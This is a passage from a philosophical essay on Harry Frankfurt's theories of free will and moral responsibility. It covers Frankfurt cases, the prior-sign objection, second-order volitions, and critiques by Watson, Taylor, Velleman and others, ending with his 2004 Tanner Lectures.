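This does not show that determinism is harmless to responsibility. Black never intervenes, but in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature both leave Jones only one option and produce his action. Frankfurt saw this difficulty. He considered a weaker principle, that a person is not responsible if he acted *because* he could not have done otherwise, but admitted that it would serve incompatibilists nearly as well as the original. He proposed instead that a person is not responsible if he acted *only* because he could not have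 done otherwise. Frankfurt argued that when a man offers the excuse that he had to do something, we take him to mean that it wasn't what he really wanted to do. If he also did it because he really wanted to, the excuse may fail. This principle relies on a difference between what someone really wants and what merely moves him, which Frankfurt did not explain until 1971.

### The prior-sign objection

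Black has to know what Jones will decide before Jones decides it. Frankfurt suggested in a footnote that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to choose one option and never when he is about to choose the other. Robert Kane and David Widerker, among others, based the main objection to Frankfurt cases on how reliable such a sign could be.

If the sign guarantees the decision, then something settled what Jones would decide before he decided it, and an incompatibilist will not agree that he is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones could have shown it and still decided the other way, so he had an alternative. *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples* (Cain, 2014) quotes Kane's version, which describes the problem from Black's side. If Black waits until Jones has chosen, he is too late to interfere, and if he acts in advance to make sure of the choice,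 Black is responsible for it and Jones is not.

Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, gives a two-step reply for the deterministic version. In his story, Jones will vote for the Democrat if his left eyebrow goes up beforehand and for the Republican if his right one does. Black sees the left eyebrow rise and, knowing that determinism is true, concludes that he will not need to intervene. Fischer first asks us to agree only that *if* Jones is not responsible, the reason is not his lack of alternatives, because Black's readiness to intervene is plainly irrelevant to what Jones deserves. He then argues separately about whether determinism threatens responsibility in some other way. This avoids assuming what he needs to prove. But an incompatibilist who thinks that determinism had already removed Jones's alternatives will say that Black makes no difference to them, so Black's irrelevance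 does not show whether alternatives matter.

Others have tried to construct cases without determinism. In one by Derk Pereboom, a man named Joe is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a moral reason struck him with a certain force, and nothing determines whether one will. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make Joe choose to cheat if one did. No such reason strikes him, so the device stays idle and Joe cheats. Nothing determined beforehand that he would cheat without the device's intervention, but he could not have decided to be honest, because the moral reason he needed would first have set off the device.

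Joe could still have had the thought, and Jones could have raised the other eyebrow. Fischer calls these remaining alternatives "mere flickers of freedom" and argues that they are too slight to make anyone responsible. He seems right about the eyebrow, which Jones does not raise voluntarily. His argument is weaker in Joe's case, because people can often bring a moral reason to mind if they try, and we sometimes blame them for not trying.

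Alfred Mele and David Robb constructed a case without the sign. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a set moment unless Jones makes it himself at that moment. Jones does make it himself. The process must also prevent every other decision Jones might have made. Critics doubt that a brain in which only one decision remains possible differs much from a brain in which that decision is determined.

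Kane had argued that no prior-sign case could work if the choice remains undetermined until it occurs. Cain points out that "undetermined until it occurs" could mean either that no single earlier moment settled the choice or that all the earlier moments together did not settle it. To show the difference, he imagines an atom that moves at random but never jumps, and a controller who wants it to be at point P at time t. For every positive whole number n, the controller will step in if the atom is not within 1/n of a metre of P when less than 1/n of a second remains. At any moment before t, the atom could still go elsewhere if left to itself. But if it stays within these limits until t, its distance from P shrinks towards zero, and since it cannot jump, it must be at P at t. If it strays outside them, the controller still has time to act.

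Cain thinks that libertarians need only moment-by-moment indeterminism. If he is right, Kane has not proved that such cases are impossible. This leaves open whether a human decision could approach its outcome as the atom does. Cain still considers Frankfurt cases highly problematic for other reasons.

Fischer granted in 2012 that nobody had produced a case in which the agent has no alternative at all and still seems responsible. He also reported that some journals had stopped accepting papers on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found little consensus eight years later. The cases have made the principle harder to defend, though philosophers still dispute whether they refute it. Someone who relies on a flicker to save the principle has to explain why such a small alternative should make the difference between guilt and innocence.

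### Desires about desires

Frankfurt set out his theory of the will in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which Watson reprinted in his anthology. He started by asking what distinguishes persons from other creatures that have minds and bodies. In his sense of the word, members of another species might be persons, and some human beings might not be. He looked for the difference in the structure of the will.

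A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something or not to do it. When a craving overcomes the dinner guest, she has at least two such desires, to drink the wine and to leave it alone. People can have first-order desires without knowing it, or be wrong about which ones they have.

A person's *will*, in Frankfurt's sense, is the desire that moves her, or would move her, "all the way to action". It differs from her intention. She may have firmly intended to refuse a drink, but if she takes it because she craves it, the craving is her will.

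A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt thought that many animals want things and some even appear to deliberate, but only humans seem able to want to have different desires.

A *second-order volition* is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Frankfurt distinguished it from other second-order desires with the example of a physician who treats drug addicts and believes he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to feel a real desire for the drug that inclines him to some extent to take it. But he doesn't want to take it, and may even arrange things so that he can't. He therefore has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. He need not desire the drug yet, whereas someone who wants a desire to be her will must normally have that desire already. Frankfurt mentioned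 a possible exception, a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, without knowing what it is.

Frankfurt used the word *wanton* for an agent that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. All nonhuman animals that have desires are wantons, as are very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton may think carefully and skilfully about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires is the strongest. Frankfurt concluded that someone is a person because of her will rather than her reason, though she needs reason to become aware of her will and form preferences about it. These preferences need not be moral or wise. He allowed that someone might form a second-order volition capriciously, without serious thought about what was at stake.

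Frankfurt could use these terms to explain what the guest means. Both desires are hers in a literal sense, but she wants to be moved by the desire to leave the wine alone. By forming that second-order volition, she identifies herself with one desire and withdraws from the other. Unlike Green, Frankfurt holds that a person can identify herself with one desire even when she acts on the other.

### Three addicts

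Frankfurt illustrated the theory with three drug addicts whose addiction has the same physical basis and is equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always fails. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, perhaps because of conditioning, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade, he would try to revive it.

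| Addict | What he wants to do | What he wants his will to be | Is his will free? | Does he take the drug of his own free will? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unwilling** | Both to take the drug and to refrain | The desire to refrain | No. The craving moves him against his preference. | No |
| **Wanton** | To take the drug, and perhaps also to refrain | He has no preference | No. He has no second-order volition for his will to match. | No, because there is no will that he wants |
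| **Willing** | To take the drug | The desire for the drug | No. The craving would move him whatever he preferred. | Yes |

Frankfurt did not state the answer in the last column for the wanton, but it follows from his account. The unwilling addict can truly say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own, even though it is one of his desires. The wanton cannot say this, because he has not taken sides between his desires and so neither wins nor loses when one of them prevails.

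Frankfurt did not discuss whether the wanton is to blame. Greenspan, writing about her own years as a smoker, compares somebody who has never cared whether she smokes with a cat. Both are wantons about the desire in question, but we would hold only the smoker responsible. Greenspan suggests this is because the smoker has failed to use her general capacity to reflect on her desires and control them. Her suggestion is reasonable, but it adds to the 1971 theory because it bases responsibility partly on what a person could have done with her capacities, and not only on how her desires are arranged when she acts.

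Greenspan also says that she was responsible for smoking when she gave in to the urge against her higher-order desire to stop. This doesn't contradict Frankfurt's account of the unwilling addict, because she could have exercised more self-control and the addict could not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real addictions do not seem to be as irresistible as Frankfurt's examples require. He uses the examples to make a conceptual point, but they are a poor guide to how far we should excuse actual addicts.

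### A free will and acting of one's own free will

Frankfurt held that the willing addict's will is not free, but that the addict still takes the drug of his own free will. These claims are compatible because Frankfurt distinguished having a free will from acting of one's own free will.

Frankfurt explained freedom of the will by analogy with freedom of action. Someone has freedom of action if she is free to do what she wants, and freedom of the will if she is free to have the will she wants. Neither requires the other. An animal may be free to run wherever it likes without having a free will. A woman who has lost her freedom of action without realising it may still form her desires and make up her mind as freely as before.

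Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, spells the idea out as three conditions. A person has freedom of the will with respect to a certain will, W, if

1. her will was W,
2. she wanted her will to be W, and
3. if she had wanted to have a different will, she would have had that one.

The willing addict meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because he would still take the drug if he turned against his addiction. Yet he takes it of his own free will in Frankfurt's sense, for which it is enough that he does what he wants to do, does it because he wants to, and is moved by the will he wants. He can't complain that the craving was forced on him or that he was a bystander to it, because he has made it his own.

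On Frankfurt's view, only this second kind of freedom matters for responsibility. Having a free will means that one's will could have been different, so requiring it for responsibility would bring back the principle of alternate possibilities. Frankfurt had already argued that responsibility depends on what actually led someone to act, and in his 1971 theory he described more precisely what to look for there.

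The willing addict is a less clear case than Jones, however, because his addiction is at work when he takes the drug, whereas Black does nothing. Frankfurt described the addict's desire for the drug as overdetermined, meaning that it has two sufficient causes. It moves him because he is addicted and also because he wants it to. Since he does not take the drug *only* because he has to, he may be responsible under the principle Frankfurt proposed in 1969. Someone who thinks compulsion always excuses need not accept this. In 1983 Frankfurt offered a clearer case, in which a man who doesn't know he is addicted decides to take the drug for the pleasure he expects. His addiction would have driven him to take it if he had not decided to, but it stays dormant. That makes it much easier to agree that the addiction is irrelevant, but it also makes the case less informative about determinism, which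 is always at work if it is true.

### Whether the theory is neutral on determinism

Frankfurt's definitions do not specify how a person came to have her desires, so he described his conception of free will as apparently neutral on determinism. It seemed conceivable to him that causes beyond people's control determine that some of them are free to have the wills they want and others are not, and he saw only a harmless appearance of paradox in this. It also seemed conceivable to him that people come to have this freedom by chance. Some philosophers, such as Chisholm, believe that things can come about in a third way, neither by chance nor through a sequence of natural causes. If they can, Frankfurt held, people might come to have free will in that way too.

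This may seem to conflict with Frankfurt's remark that a person can feel the lack of a free will when she realises that the match between her will and her second-order volition is not her own doing but "only a happy chance". But getting the will one wants by luck on a particular occasion differs from being lucky enough to be someone who can bring her will into line with her preferences, and only the first seems to be a lack of freedom.

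The argument is more secure for acting of one's own free will than for having a free will. Whether the guest was moved by the desire she wanted to be moved by is a fact about her mind at the dinner, and it could be the same whether or not the distant past had settled it. But Frankfurt defined a free will as one that could have been different, and incompatibilists deny that a determined person's will could have been different. Frankfurt called the meaning of "could have done otherwise" a vexed question and left it open. In Sider's third condition, the phrase is a conditional about what the person's will would have been if she had wanted another one, which makes free will compatible with determinism. Chisholm had attacked this kind of reading because the person may have been unable to want another will. Frankfurt's examples therefore support the separability claim for ownership, but they don't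 show that free will as he defined it is possible in a deterministic world.

### Whether this is all the freedom one could want

Frankfurt thought a theory of free will should explain why we want it and why we don't attribute it to animals, and he believed his own did both. On his theory, we want free will because having it satisfies our second-order volitions and lacking it leaves us helpless before our own desires. We don't attribute it to animals because they have no second-order volitions. He raised his objections about the rabbit and the moving hand to show that Chisholm's theory explained neither.

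Frankfurt's point about the hand was that a man who would notice no difference if he interrupted the natural order of causes has no concrete basis for preferring one state of affairs to the other. He did not mean that nobody could tell whether such an interruption had occurred. He noted that physiologists might well find a sufficient physical cause for every relevant event in the brain, which would show that Chisholm's conditions are never met. His argument about preference moves too quickly, because people care about many things that make no difference to their experience, such as whether a friend's affection is sincere. Chisholm wanted his prime movers because he thought that nobody could be responsible without them, so Frankfurt needs his account of responsibility as well as the question about the rabbit to answer him.

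Frankfurt also claimed that someone who is free both to do what he wants and to want what he wants to want has "all the freedom it is possible to desire or to conceive". Several philosophers have disagreed.

In the introduction to his anthology, Watson accepts that controlling our motives through higher-order attitudes is an important part of freedom, but denies that it is all we could intelligibly want. He asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to like the lives it has chosen for them, might have effective second-order volitions. If they do, they have what Frankfurt describes but still seem to lack a freedom worth having. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) thinks the missing freedom is the power to be the ultimate originator of at least some of one's own ends. Frankfurt could ask him, as he asked Chisholm, why anyone should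 want this. The example of the conditioned citizens gives a better reason than the physics of hand movements, because most readers would not want to change places with them.

Helm's objection in *Freedom of the Heart* concerns what a person cares about, not where desires come from. He describes Martin, an executive absorbed in his career, who realizes that he is missing his children's lives and is disturbed that he feels no great loss. Martin resolves to spend more time at home and to *care* more about what his children care about. He may succeed in the first and fail in the second. He could make the desire to attend the school play his will every time and still find each visit a chore. Helm concludes that the freedom to care about what one wants to care about is distinct from both freedom of action and freedom of the will.

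Helm seems right that Frankfurt's claim was too strong. Martin's wish resembles the physician's in that it is a wish to have a certain attitude, not only to be moved to act by a certain desire. Frankfurt had set the physician's wish aside as bordering on the precious and irrelevant to the will. Martin's case shows that wishes of this kind can be among the most serious a person has.

Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, makes the more sweeping criticism that the appeal to second-order volitions leaves no room for freedom at all. If a person's commitment to a desire is decisive enough to end further questions, it fixes which desires may move her and leaves nothing open. If it is not decisive, she can ask whether she wants the volition she has, and so on without end. The complaint that nothing is left open begs the question, because Frankfurt denies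 that freedom consists in leaving things open. But Norris also asks what entitles a second-order volition to overrule the desires beneath it, and this question needs an answer whatever one thinks about determinism. Watson raised a similar doubt in 1975.

### Fully but not solely responsible

If people whose actions are determined can act of their own free will, then perhaps people whose desires someone else has arranged can too. Frankfurt accepted this in his main text and developed it in a footnote. He said that if another person deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction, both may be *fully* responsible for the addict's taking the drug, though neither is *solely* responsible.

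He explained the distinction with a lamp that either of two switches will turn on. Two people, neither of whom knows about the other, flick one switch each at the same moment. Neither is solely responsible for the light's going on, but each is fully responsible, because each did everything needed to turn it on. Frankfurt therefore thought we should not assume that holding the person who caused the addiction responsible makes the addict less responsible.

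The lamp example shows that two people can both be fully responsible for the same result, but not that the addict and the person who addicted him are such a pair. The people at the switches act independently, whereas the schemer acts through the addict, and anyone who thinks this makes the addict a mere instrument will not be persuaded by the comparison. Frankfurt claimed only that the addict *may* be fully responsible, and he chose a case that favours this answer. The schemer has given the man a craving, but as far as the footnote indicates, the man's delight in it is his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a harder version, in which the drug has impaired his judgement and so produced the willingness too. Later critics imagined cases in which somebody had implanted both the desire and the second-order volition that endorses it.

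## Whether higher-order desires speak for the person, 1975 to 2004

In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson raised a doubt about Frankfurt's theory that is simpler than the problem of implanted volitions and applies even when nobody has interfered with the person's mind. When the dinner guest craves wine and wants the craving not to move her, Frankfurt takes the second desire to be her side of the conflict. But she finds both desires in herself, and it is unclear why the second should speak for her just because it is about the first. Frankfurt kept returning to this doubt over the next three decades.

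Watson started from the familiar view that people are free to the extent that they can get what they want. On this view, a kleptomaniac steals freely, because he wants to steal and is able to. Isaiah Berlin had used cases like this against compatibilists. If determinism is true, he asked, what reason could we give for holding people responsible that would not apply equally to "compulsive choosers" such as kleptomaniacs? Some philosophers concluded that a free action must break the chain of causes. Watson thought the familiar view only needed a better account of wanting.

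### Wanting and valuing

Watson took his account from Plato. Hume held that we work out the facts by reason and get our ends from desire. Watson explains their disagreement using decision theory, in which a person assigns each possible outcome a number for its worth, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Hume thought we use reason only for the calculation, while Plato thought we also use it to assign the numbers. On Plato's view, to think something good is already to want it, so reason can move us to act, but we can also want things that we do not think good at all.

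A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent's face with his racquet. Neither thinks the act has even a little value for other considerations to outweigh. Frankfurt later gave a version of the same example, in which a father has an unexpected desire to kill his son.

Such estrangement can also last. Watson contrasts a celibate, who thinks sex is good but a life without it will be more fulfilling, with a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Only the celibate believes he is giving something up. Watson admits that an unsatisfied desire may make the second man miserable and so give him a reason to do something about it. But this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and a cold shower would do that as well as satisfying it would.

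Watson did not mean that appetites are base and values noble. Many people value dining partly because they get hungry, and would think it a loss if tasteless capsules nourished them and permanently ended their hunger. Moral language does not always express a value either. A woman brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may still shrink from it when she no longer sees any reason to stay married, and her aversion is then as independent of her judgement as hunger is.

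Watson defines a person's *valuational system* as the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, yield her judgements about what is best to do. Her *motivational system* is the set of considerations that move her to act. The two must largely overlap, because we would doubt that someone valued a thing if it never inclined her to act. When the two conflict, she can act unfreely. The guest judges it best to refuse the wine, but her craving makes her take it. Her own will keeps her from getting what she most wants, in the sense of what she most values.

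Watson also gave a reason why values speak for a person. Someone can reject one of her values only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. If she rejected all of them at once, she would have no standpoint left and would lose her identity as an agent. This argument shows that an agent must have some values, but not that any particular value is her own rather than merely present in her. In his 1982 introduction, Watson admitted that the problem of brainwashed citizens, which he had raised against Frankfurt, applied equally to his own theory.

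Watson bases his claim that determinism makes no difference to which actions we ordinarily call free on his account of why compelled actions are unfree. A kleptomaniac's desires to steal might arise randomly, and we would still think his thefts unfree because the desires operate independently of his judgement. Watson later considered the incompatibilist reply that we excuse a phobic person because we have found a cause outside her control, and that determinism would extend this excuse to everybody. He called this a hasty induction from a few sketchy cases. Explanations of phobias are probably not strictly deterministic, and other features of such cases, such as a motive hidden from the person who has it, may explain the excuse better. This is good evidence for separability, but determinism could still be a second, independent threat to freedom, as Watson recognised when he declined to defend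 compatibilism.

Compulsion must involve more than a mismatch between values and motives, however. Someone who eats a third slice of cake against her better judgement shows the same mismatch as the kleptomaniac, yet we think she could have stopped. Watson conceded in a footnote that his distinction does not separate weakness of will from compulsion, and he said elsewhere in the essay that he had still to show that unfree agents are *unable* to get what they value. The natural way to fill this gap is to say that the weak person could have done otherwise and the compelled person could not, but compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about what "could have done otherwise" means.

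### The regress and the question of authority

Watson asked why someone could not be a wanton about her own second-order desires. Suppose the guest wants her craving not to move her, but also wants it to move her just this once, because her friends tease her for being cautious. She might not care which of these second-order desires wins, just as Frankfurt's wanton does not care which of his cravings wins. To add second-order desires to a conflict, Watson wrote, "is just to increase the number of contenders".

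Frankfurt's theory therefore seems to face a dilemma about what gives a second-order volition its authority:

1. If it speaks for the person only because a third-order desire supports it, the third-order desire needs support from a fourth-order desire, and so on without end.
2. If it needs no such support, the series has stopped at an arbitrary point, and the highest desire has no better claim to speak for her than the craving had.

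Frankfurt could avoid a regress of desires by saying that something other than a further desire gives the highest-order desire its authority. But that other thing would then explain why a choice is the person's own, and the hierarchy of desires would be secondary.

Watson thought Frankfurt had the order of explanation backwards. People who deliberate usually ask what is worth doing, not which of their desires should move them, and they often come to value an option they had not wanted before. The guest wants her desire for a clear head to prevail because she has decided that a clear head is worth more than the wine. Her second-order volition gets its authority from that judgement. This seems right about most deliberation. It fits less well when a smoker is trying to give up, since her question is about her own desires, but Watson claimed only that evaluation generally comes first.

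Frankfurt had seen the threat of a regress in 1971. He remarked that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" prevent someone from refusing to identify with any desire until she forms one of a higher order. His solution was that a decisive commitment to a first-order desire "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a man wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise. Frankfurt thought it made little difference whether we say that the commitment implicitly generates an endless series of confirming desires or that it makes it pointless to ask about them.

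Nobody has infinitely many desires about concentrating on his work, except in a sense of "desire" too thin to explain anything. A question can lack a point for someone because he has settled it or because, like the wanton, he has never cared about it. Frankfurt insisted that the man who wants to concentrate on his work is not indifferent, because he has *decided* that no question about his will remains. Watson replied that this is either an arbitrary refusal to consider desires of a still higher order or a sign that commitment matters rather than the order of a desire. In that case, he added, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action without forming any desire about their desires.

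Frankfurt could deal more easily with the guest who is torn between two second-order desires. He had said in 1971 that an unresolved conflict at that level may leave someone with no second-order volition, and in severe cases makes her a helpless bystander to whatever moves her. But this reply does not help with a person whose single, unopposed second-order desire just happens to be there.

### Acting willingly against one's own judgement

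Watson's theory has its own difficulty, which Sidgwick had already raised against Green. Suppose that on another evening the guest thinks it would be best, all things considered, to go home early and sober, but she cheerfully stays and drinks, with no craving or inner struggle. Her motives don't match her values, so Watson's 1975 theory suggests that her action is unfree. Yet she doesn't disown any part of it. Watson later acknowledged such cases, conceding that an activity "may not be thought best but it is fun, or thrilling" (quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare).

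If Watson replied that the guest must value the party most because she stays so willingly, valuing would no longer mean judging something good, and any willing action would express one's values. The same notes mention David Lewis's proposal that to value something is to desire to desire it, which would bring Watson's theory back to Frankfurt's. In a reply to Watson published in 2002, Frankfurt held that a person can identify with a desire that she does not approve of or that she thinks trivial. The example of the cheerful drinker supports this view. People own many actions that they do not think best, so judging an action best cannot be necessary for owning it, though disowning a desire may often involve judging it bad.

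Charles Taylor suggested that only some evaluations have the authority Frankfurt was looking for. In "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which Watson included in his anthology, he distinguishes two kinds of people who reflect on their desires. A *simple weigher* compares the things he happens to want. He puts off lunch so that he can swim first, and he gives up one pleasure for another only when circumstances prevent him from having both. A *strong evaluator* also judges desires as noble or base, brave or cowardly. When she is tempted to run away, she stands her ground because running would be cowardly, even if she could run without giving up anything else she wants. No change in circumstances could let her give in to such impulses and still be brave, since resisting them is part of being brave.

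Taylor thinks strong evaluators have a depth that simple weighers lack, because they ask what kind of person to be as well as what to get. Somebody who overeats may see his problem as one of dignity and degradation, or of cholesterol and trouble climbing stairs. The description he accepts partly shapes what the problem means to him, but that description may be wrong.

Taylor's account gives second-order attitudes more weight than Frankfurt did, since he allowed that people might form second-order volitions capriciously. But it does not fully explain why these attitudes have the authority to speak for a person. The woman who shrinks from divorce could call it base or unworthy, in Taylor's vocabulary, even though her considered judgement is that she should leave. If that language expresses only her upbringing, it does not speak for her merely because it concerns what kind of person to be. Taylor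 also requires strong evaluators to accept their evaluations, but that acceptance is what the account needed to explain.

Eleonore Stump kept the hierarchy of desires but tied it to judgement. *Sanctification and Frankfurt on Free Will* (1988) sums up Frankfurtian freedom of the will in three conditions: the person has second-order volitions, none of her first-order volitions conflicts with them, and she has her first-order volitions *because of* her second-order ones. The last condition rules out a match by luck. Stump adds that a second-order volition must come from some reasoning about one's first-order desires, though the reasoning may be unconscious or bad. This makes the regress less worrying, since a third-order desire would normally rest on the same reasoning and add nothing to it. Stump also concedes much of Watson's point, because on her account the authority comes from the reasoning.

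### Making up one's mind

In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt conceded that a desire does not have authority just because it is of a higher order, and that his earlier talk of a commitment that resounds was "terribly obscure". He now distinguished two kinds of inner division, as Rostbøll explains in *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004). A person's higher-order volitions may conflict with the desire that moves her, as in the unwilling addict, or they may conflict with one another, in which case there is no settled fact about which side she is on. She becomes *wholehearted* when she resolves this second kind of conflict, which Frankfurt thought she does by making a decision.

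Frankfurt compared this to checking a sum. A man adds up some figures and checks his answer, perhaps several times. He could go on checking forever, but at some point he accepts the answer without reservation. Stopping there is not arbitrary, because he believes further accurate checks would confirm his answer. Frankfurt thought that someone who decides between her desires can stop in the same way, when she finds no conflict or doubt. He noted that "decide" comes from a word meaning "to cut off". By deciding, she makes a desire fully her own, and to that extent she "constitutes" herself.

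The comparison is of limited help. A sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone checks it, and the man stops because he has good evidence that he has found it. It is hard to say what the guest would find out by examining her desires further. If she wants to know which course is best, Watson is right that a judgement about what is worth doing comes first. If she wants to know what she would still want after more reflection, she is predicting her future desires, and we still need a reason to think those speak for her. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare offer a different reading, on which she can decide that no more checking is warranted without judging that no conflict will turn up. That makes the decision more like an act of will, but also harder to distinguish from an arbitrary stop.

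Taylor had already criticised the idea that a decision alone could create a person's deepest commitments. He used Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young Frenchman who must choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Resistance. If these claims bound the young man only because he had chosen to recognise them, he could end the dilemma at any moment by declaring that one no longer applied. He faces a dilemma only because both claims bind him before he chooses. Frankfurt did not believe that people can make themselves into whatever they like, so the example does not refute his view. But it suggests that a decision can settle which of two commitments a person will act on without being what makes either commitment the person's own.

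A decision, like a desire, can be foreign to the person who has it. David Velleman gives the example of a man who meets an old friend to patch up a minor disagreement, becomes harsher and harsher, and parts from him in anger. The man later realises that he had resolved, without noticing, to end the friendship. He may reasonably feel that his resentment, rather than he, made this decision. Rostbøll considers the possibility of such unwitting decisions the main weakness of Frankfurt's 1987 account, which Frankfurt soon gave up.

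Another problem concerns the desires a person decides against. Frankfurt describes a man who wants to compliment an acquaintance on a success and notices that, out of jealousy, he also wants to injure him. By siding with the first desire, the man turns a conflict between two desires into a conflict between himself and his jealousy. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, objects that the jealousy is still the man's own, and that he may be siding with a flattering picture of himself.

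Peeters draws here on Velleman, who compared Frankfurt's advice with the history of one of Freud's patients, known as the Rat Man. The patient loved and hated his father, but he acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred, which let the two feelings keep pulling him in opposite directions. According to Velleman, the man suffered less from ambivalence than from something like Frankfurt's cure for it. Frankfurt answered that rejecting a desire does not require hiding it from oneself. That is a fair reply, since the unwilling addict knows about his craving. But we still need a way to tell honest rejection from wishful thinking, and the person's own decision cannot provide one.

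Wholeheartedness may be more plausible as an ideal than as a test of ownership. T. M. Scanlon sees a shift in Frankfurt's work from asking when a person is open to moral appraisal to asking what makes a mind healthy. The two questions can have different answers. If a man cannot decide whether he wants to be loyal to his friend and then betrays him for money, he has not acted wholeheartedly, but we do not ordinarily regard the betrayal as any less his. The ideal is also open to dispute. *In Defense of Ambivalence*, by Feldman and Hazlett, argues that ambivalence sometimes makes a person's life go better. For instance, an emigrant who never decides whether she wants to go home may be better off for keeping both attachments.

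### Satisfaction

Frankfurt tried again in "The Faintest Passion" (1992). If a further act or attitude makes a higher-order desire one's own, someone can always ask what makes that act or attitude one's own. To avoid this regress, he proposed that a person identifies with a desire if she has a higher-order desire that endorses it and she is *satisfied* with that higher-order desire. Satisfaction is a state of her whole mind rather than a further act or attitude, and consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". She need not believe that her condition is good, approve of it or intend to keep it. She may even know that it could be improved without any sacrifice and have no interest in improving it.

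This does stop the regress. If satisfaction were another desire, we could ask whether she was satisfied with it, but it is only the absence of a wish to change, so there is nothing further to endorse. It is unclear, though, whether an absence can also give a desire authority. Velleman pointed out that a person may have no inclination to change because she is depressed or bored. Suppose the guest once fought her craving and has since sunk into apathy. She still faintly wants the craving to lead her to drink the wine, and she no longer resists that desire. It would be odd to say that she has made the craving her own when she has only stopped caring enough to oppose it.

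Frankfurt anticipated something like this. He required the person's lack of interest in change to be *reflective*, meaning that it must come from her understanding and evaluation of how things are with her. Rostbøll replies that this requirement conflicts with Frankfurt's answer to the regress, which works only if satisfaction does not require the person to do anything or take up any attitude. Satisfaction must involve evaluating herself if it is to distinguish her from a wanton, and it is hard to see how she could do that without taking a stance. Frankfurt had himself said in 1987 that he did not see how to account for reflection without a hierarchy of attitudes.

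Rostbøll overstates how closely the satisfied person resembles the wanton, since she must still have a higher-order desire that endorses what moves her, and the wanton has none. Frankfurt could also answer the charge of inconsistency. A woman might look honestly at her motives and so feel no urge to change them. Her evaluation would cause that absence without being part of it. But the same difficulty then arises for the evaluation. If she looks at herself in a mood of despair and concludes that nothing is worth changing, her satisfaction results from reflection and still does not speak for her. To exclude such cases, Frankfurt would have to say which evaluations are her own, which is the question Watson asked in 1975.

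Another complaint is that satisfaction is passive. Peeters quotes Frankfurt's 1998 claim that the will is "absolutely and perfectly active" and asks how a state that simply comes over someone can make her will her own. Rostbøll adds that it matters how a person came to be satisfied. Someone who can't resist a drug may have adapted her higher-order desires to this fact without realising it, and her contentment would then result from having no alternative. He proposes adding five conditions from the philosopher Richard Double: self-knowledge, a willingness to evaluate one's beliefs and desires critically, intelligence, power over one's own mental states, and unity as an agent.

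These conditions are reasonable, and as far as Rostbøll can tell, none of them requires the person to have been able to do otherwise. Someone can know herself and criticise her own desires whether or not earlier causes ensured that she would. So even critics who think Frankfurt's account of ownership is too thin have not needed indeterminism to improve it. Their objections weaken his analysis of ownership without undermining separability. Michael Bratman and others have since looked to a person's plans and policies for what the account lacks.

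*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* defends part of Frankfurt's project. It argues that his critics look for moral or rational foundations he never meant to provide, and miss his concern with avoiding passivity in how one cares about things. But it finds that he neglects the role of language and interpretation in our inner lives, which was Taylor's subject. The man who overeats has to work out what his desire means before he can be satisfied or dissatisfied with it.

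### The Tanner Lectures

In his Tanner Lectures at Stanford in April 2004, Frankfurt called identification "the default condition", though he had earlier described it as something people achieve by deciding. He said that most of the time we accept the feelings and desires we find in ourselves, without effort or notice, and that this acceptance makes them authentic expressions of us. We need to decide only when something in us provokes resistance. This is much truer to ordinary experience than the picture of a person checking her desires like a column of figures. But he also said that acceptance may come "in weary resignation" as well as with approval, so Velleman's point about depression applies here too.

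In these lectures Frankfurt also argued that judgements of value cannot settle what a person should care about. We can recognise that many things are valuable and reasonably take no interest in them, because they have no place in our lives. He held that what we care about is what counts, and that to care about something is to want it and be committed to going on wanting it. He supported this with a regress argument of his own. A thing is important only if it makes a difference, and the difference must itself be important, so we can never establish that anything is important unless we start from what somebody already cares about. The argument shows that justification has to start somewhere, but not that it must start with caring, since someone who shares Watson's view could start with the judgement that some things are good in themselves.

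Frankfurt rejected Aristotle's view that we are partly responsible for our characters because our own voluntary acts helped to form them. He held that a person becomes responsible for her character by *taking* responsibility for it. She does this when she identifies with some of her attitudes and dispositions, which makes them her own whether or not she caused herself to have them. In his view, our present effort to manage ourselves matters, "and not the story of how we came to be in the situation".

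He drew the opposite conclusion about tendencies that people did give themselves. If someone renounces such a tendency and struggles conscientiously against it, she remains responsible for having produced it, but not for still having it or for anything it makes her do, because it now moves her against her will.

The lectures contain little argument for this. Frankfurt's view avoids Aristotle's regress, since it does not trace responsibility back to earlier choices. It also fits the way people sometimes deal with an inherited bad temper. A woman who says "this is mine to deal with" has changed her relation to her temper, though she did nothing to cause it. But "take responsibility" has more than one meaning. Parents take responsibility for a window their child has broken when they pay for it, and nobody infers that they broke it or deserve blame. Frankfurt has described how someone can take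 charge of her character, but he would need a further argument to show that she can therefore be blamed for what her character leads her to do.

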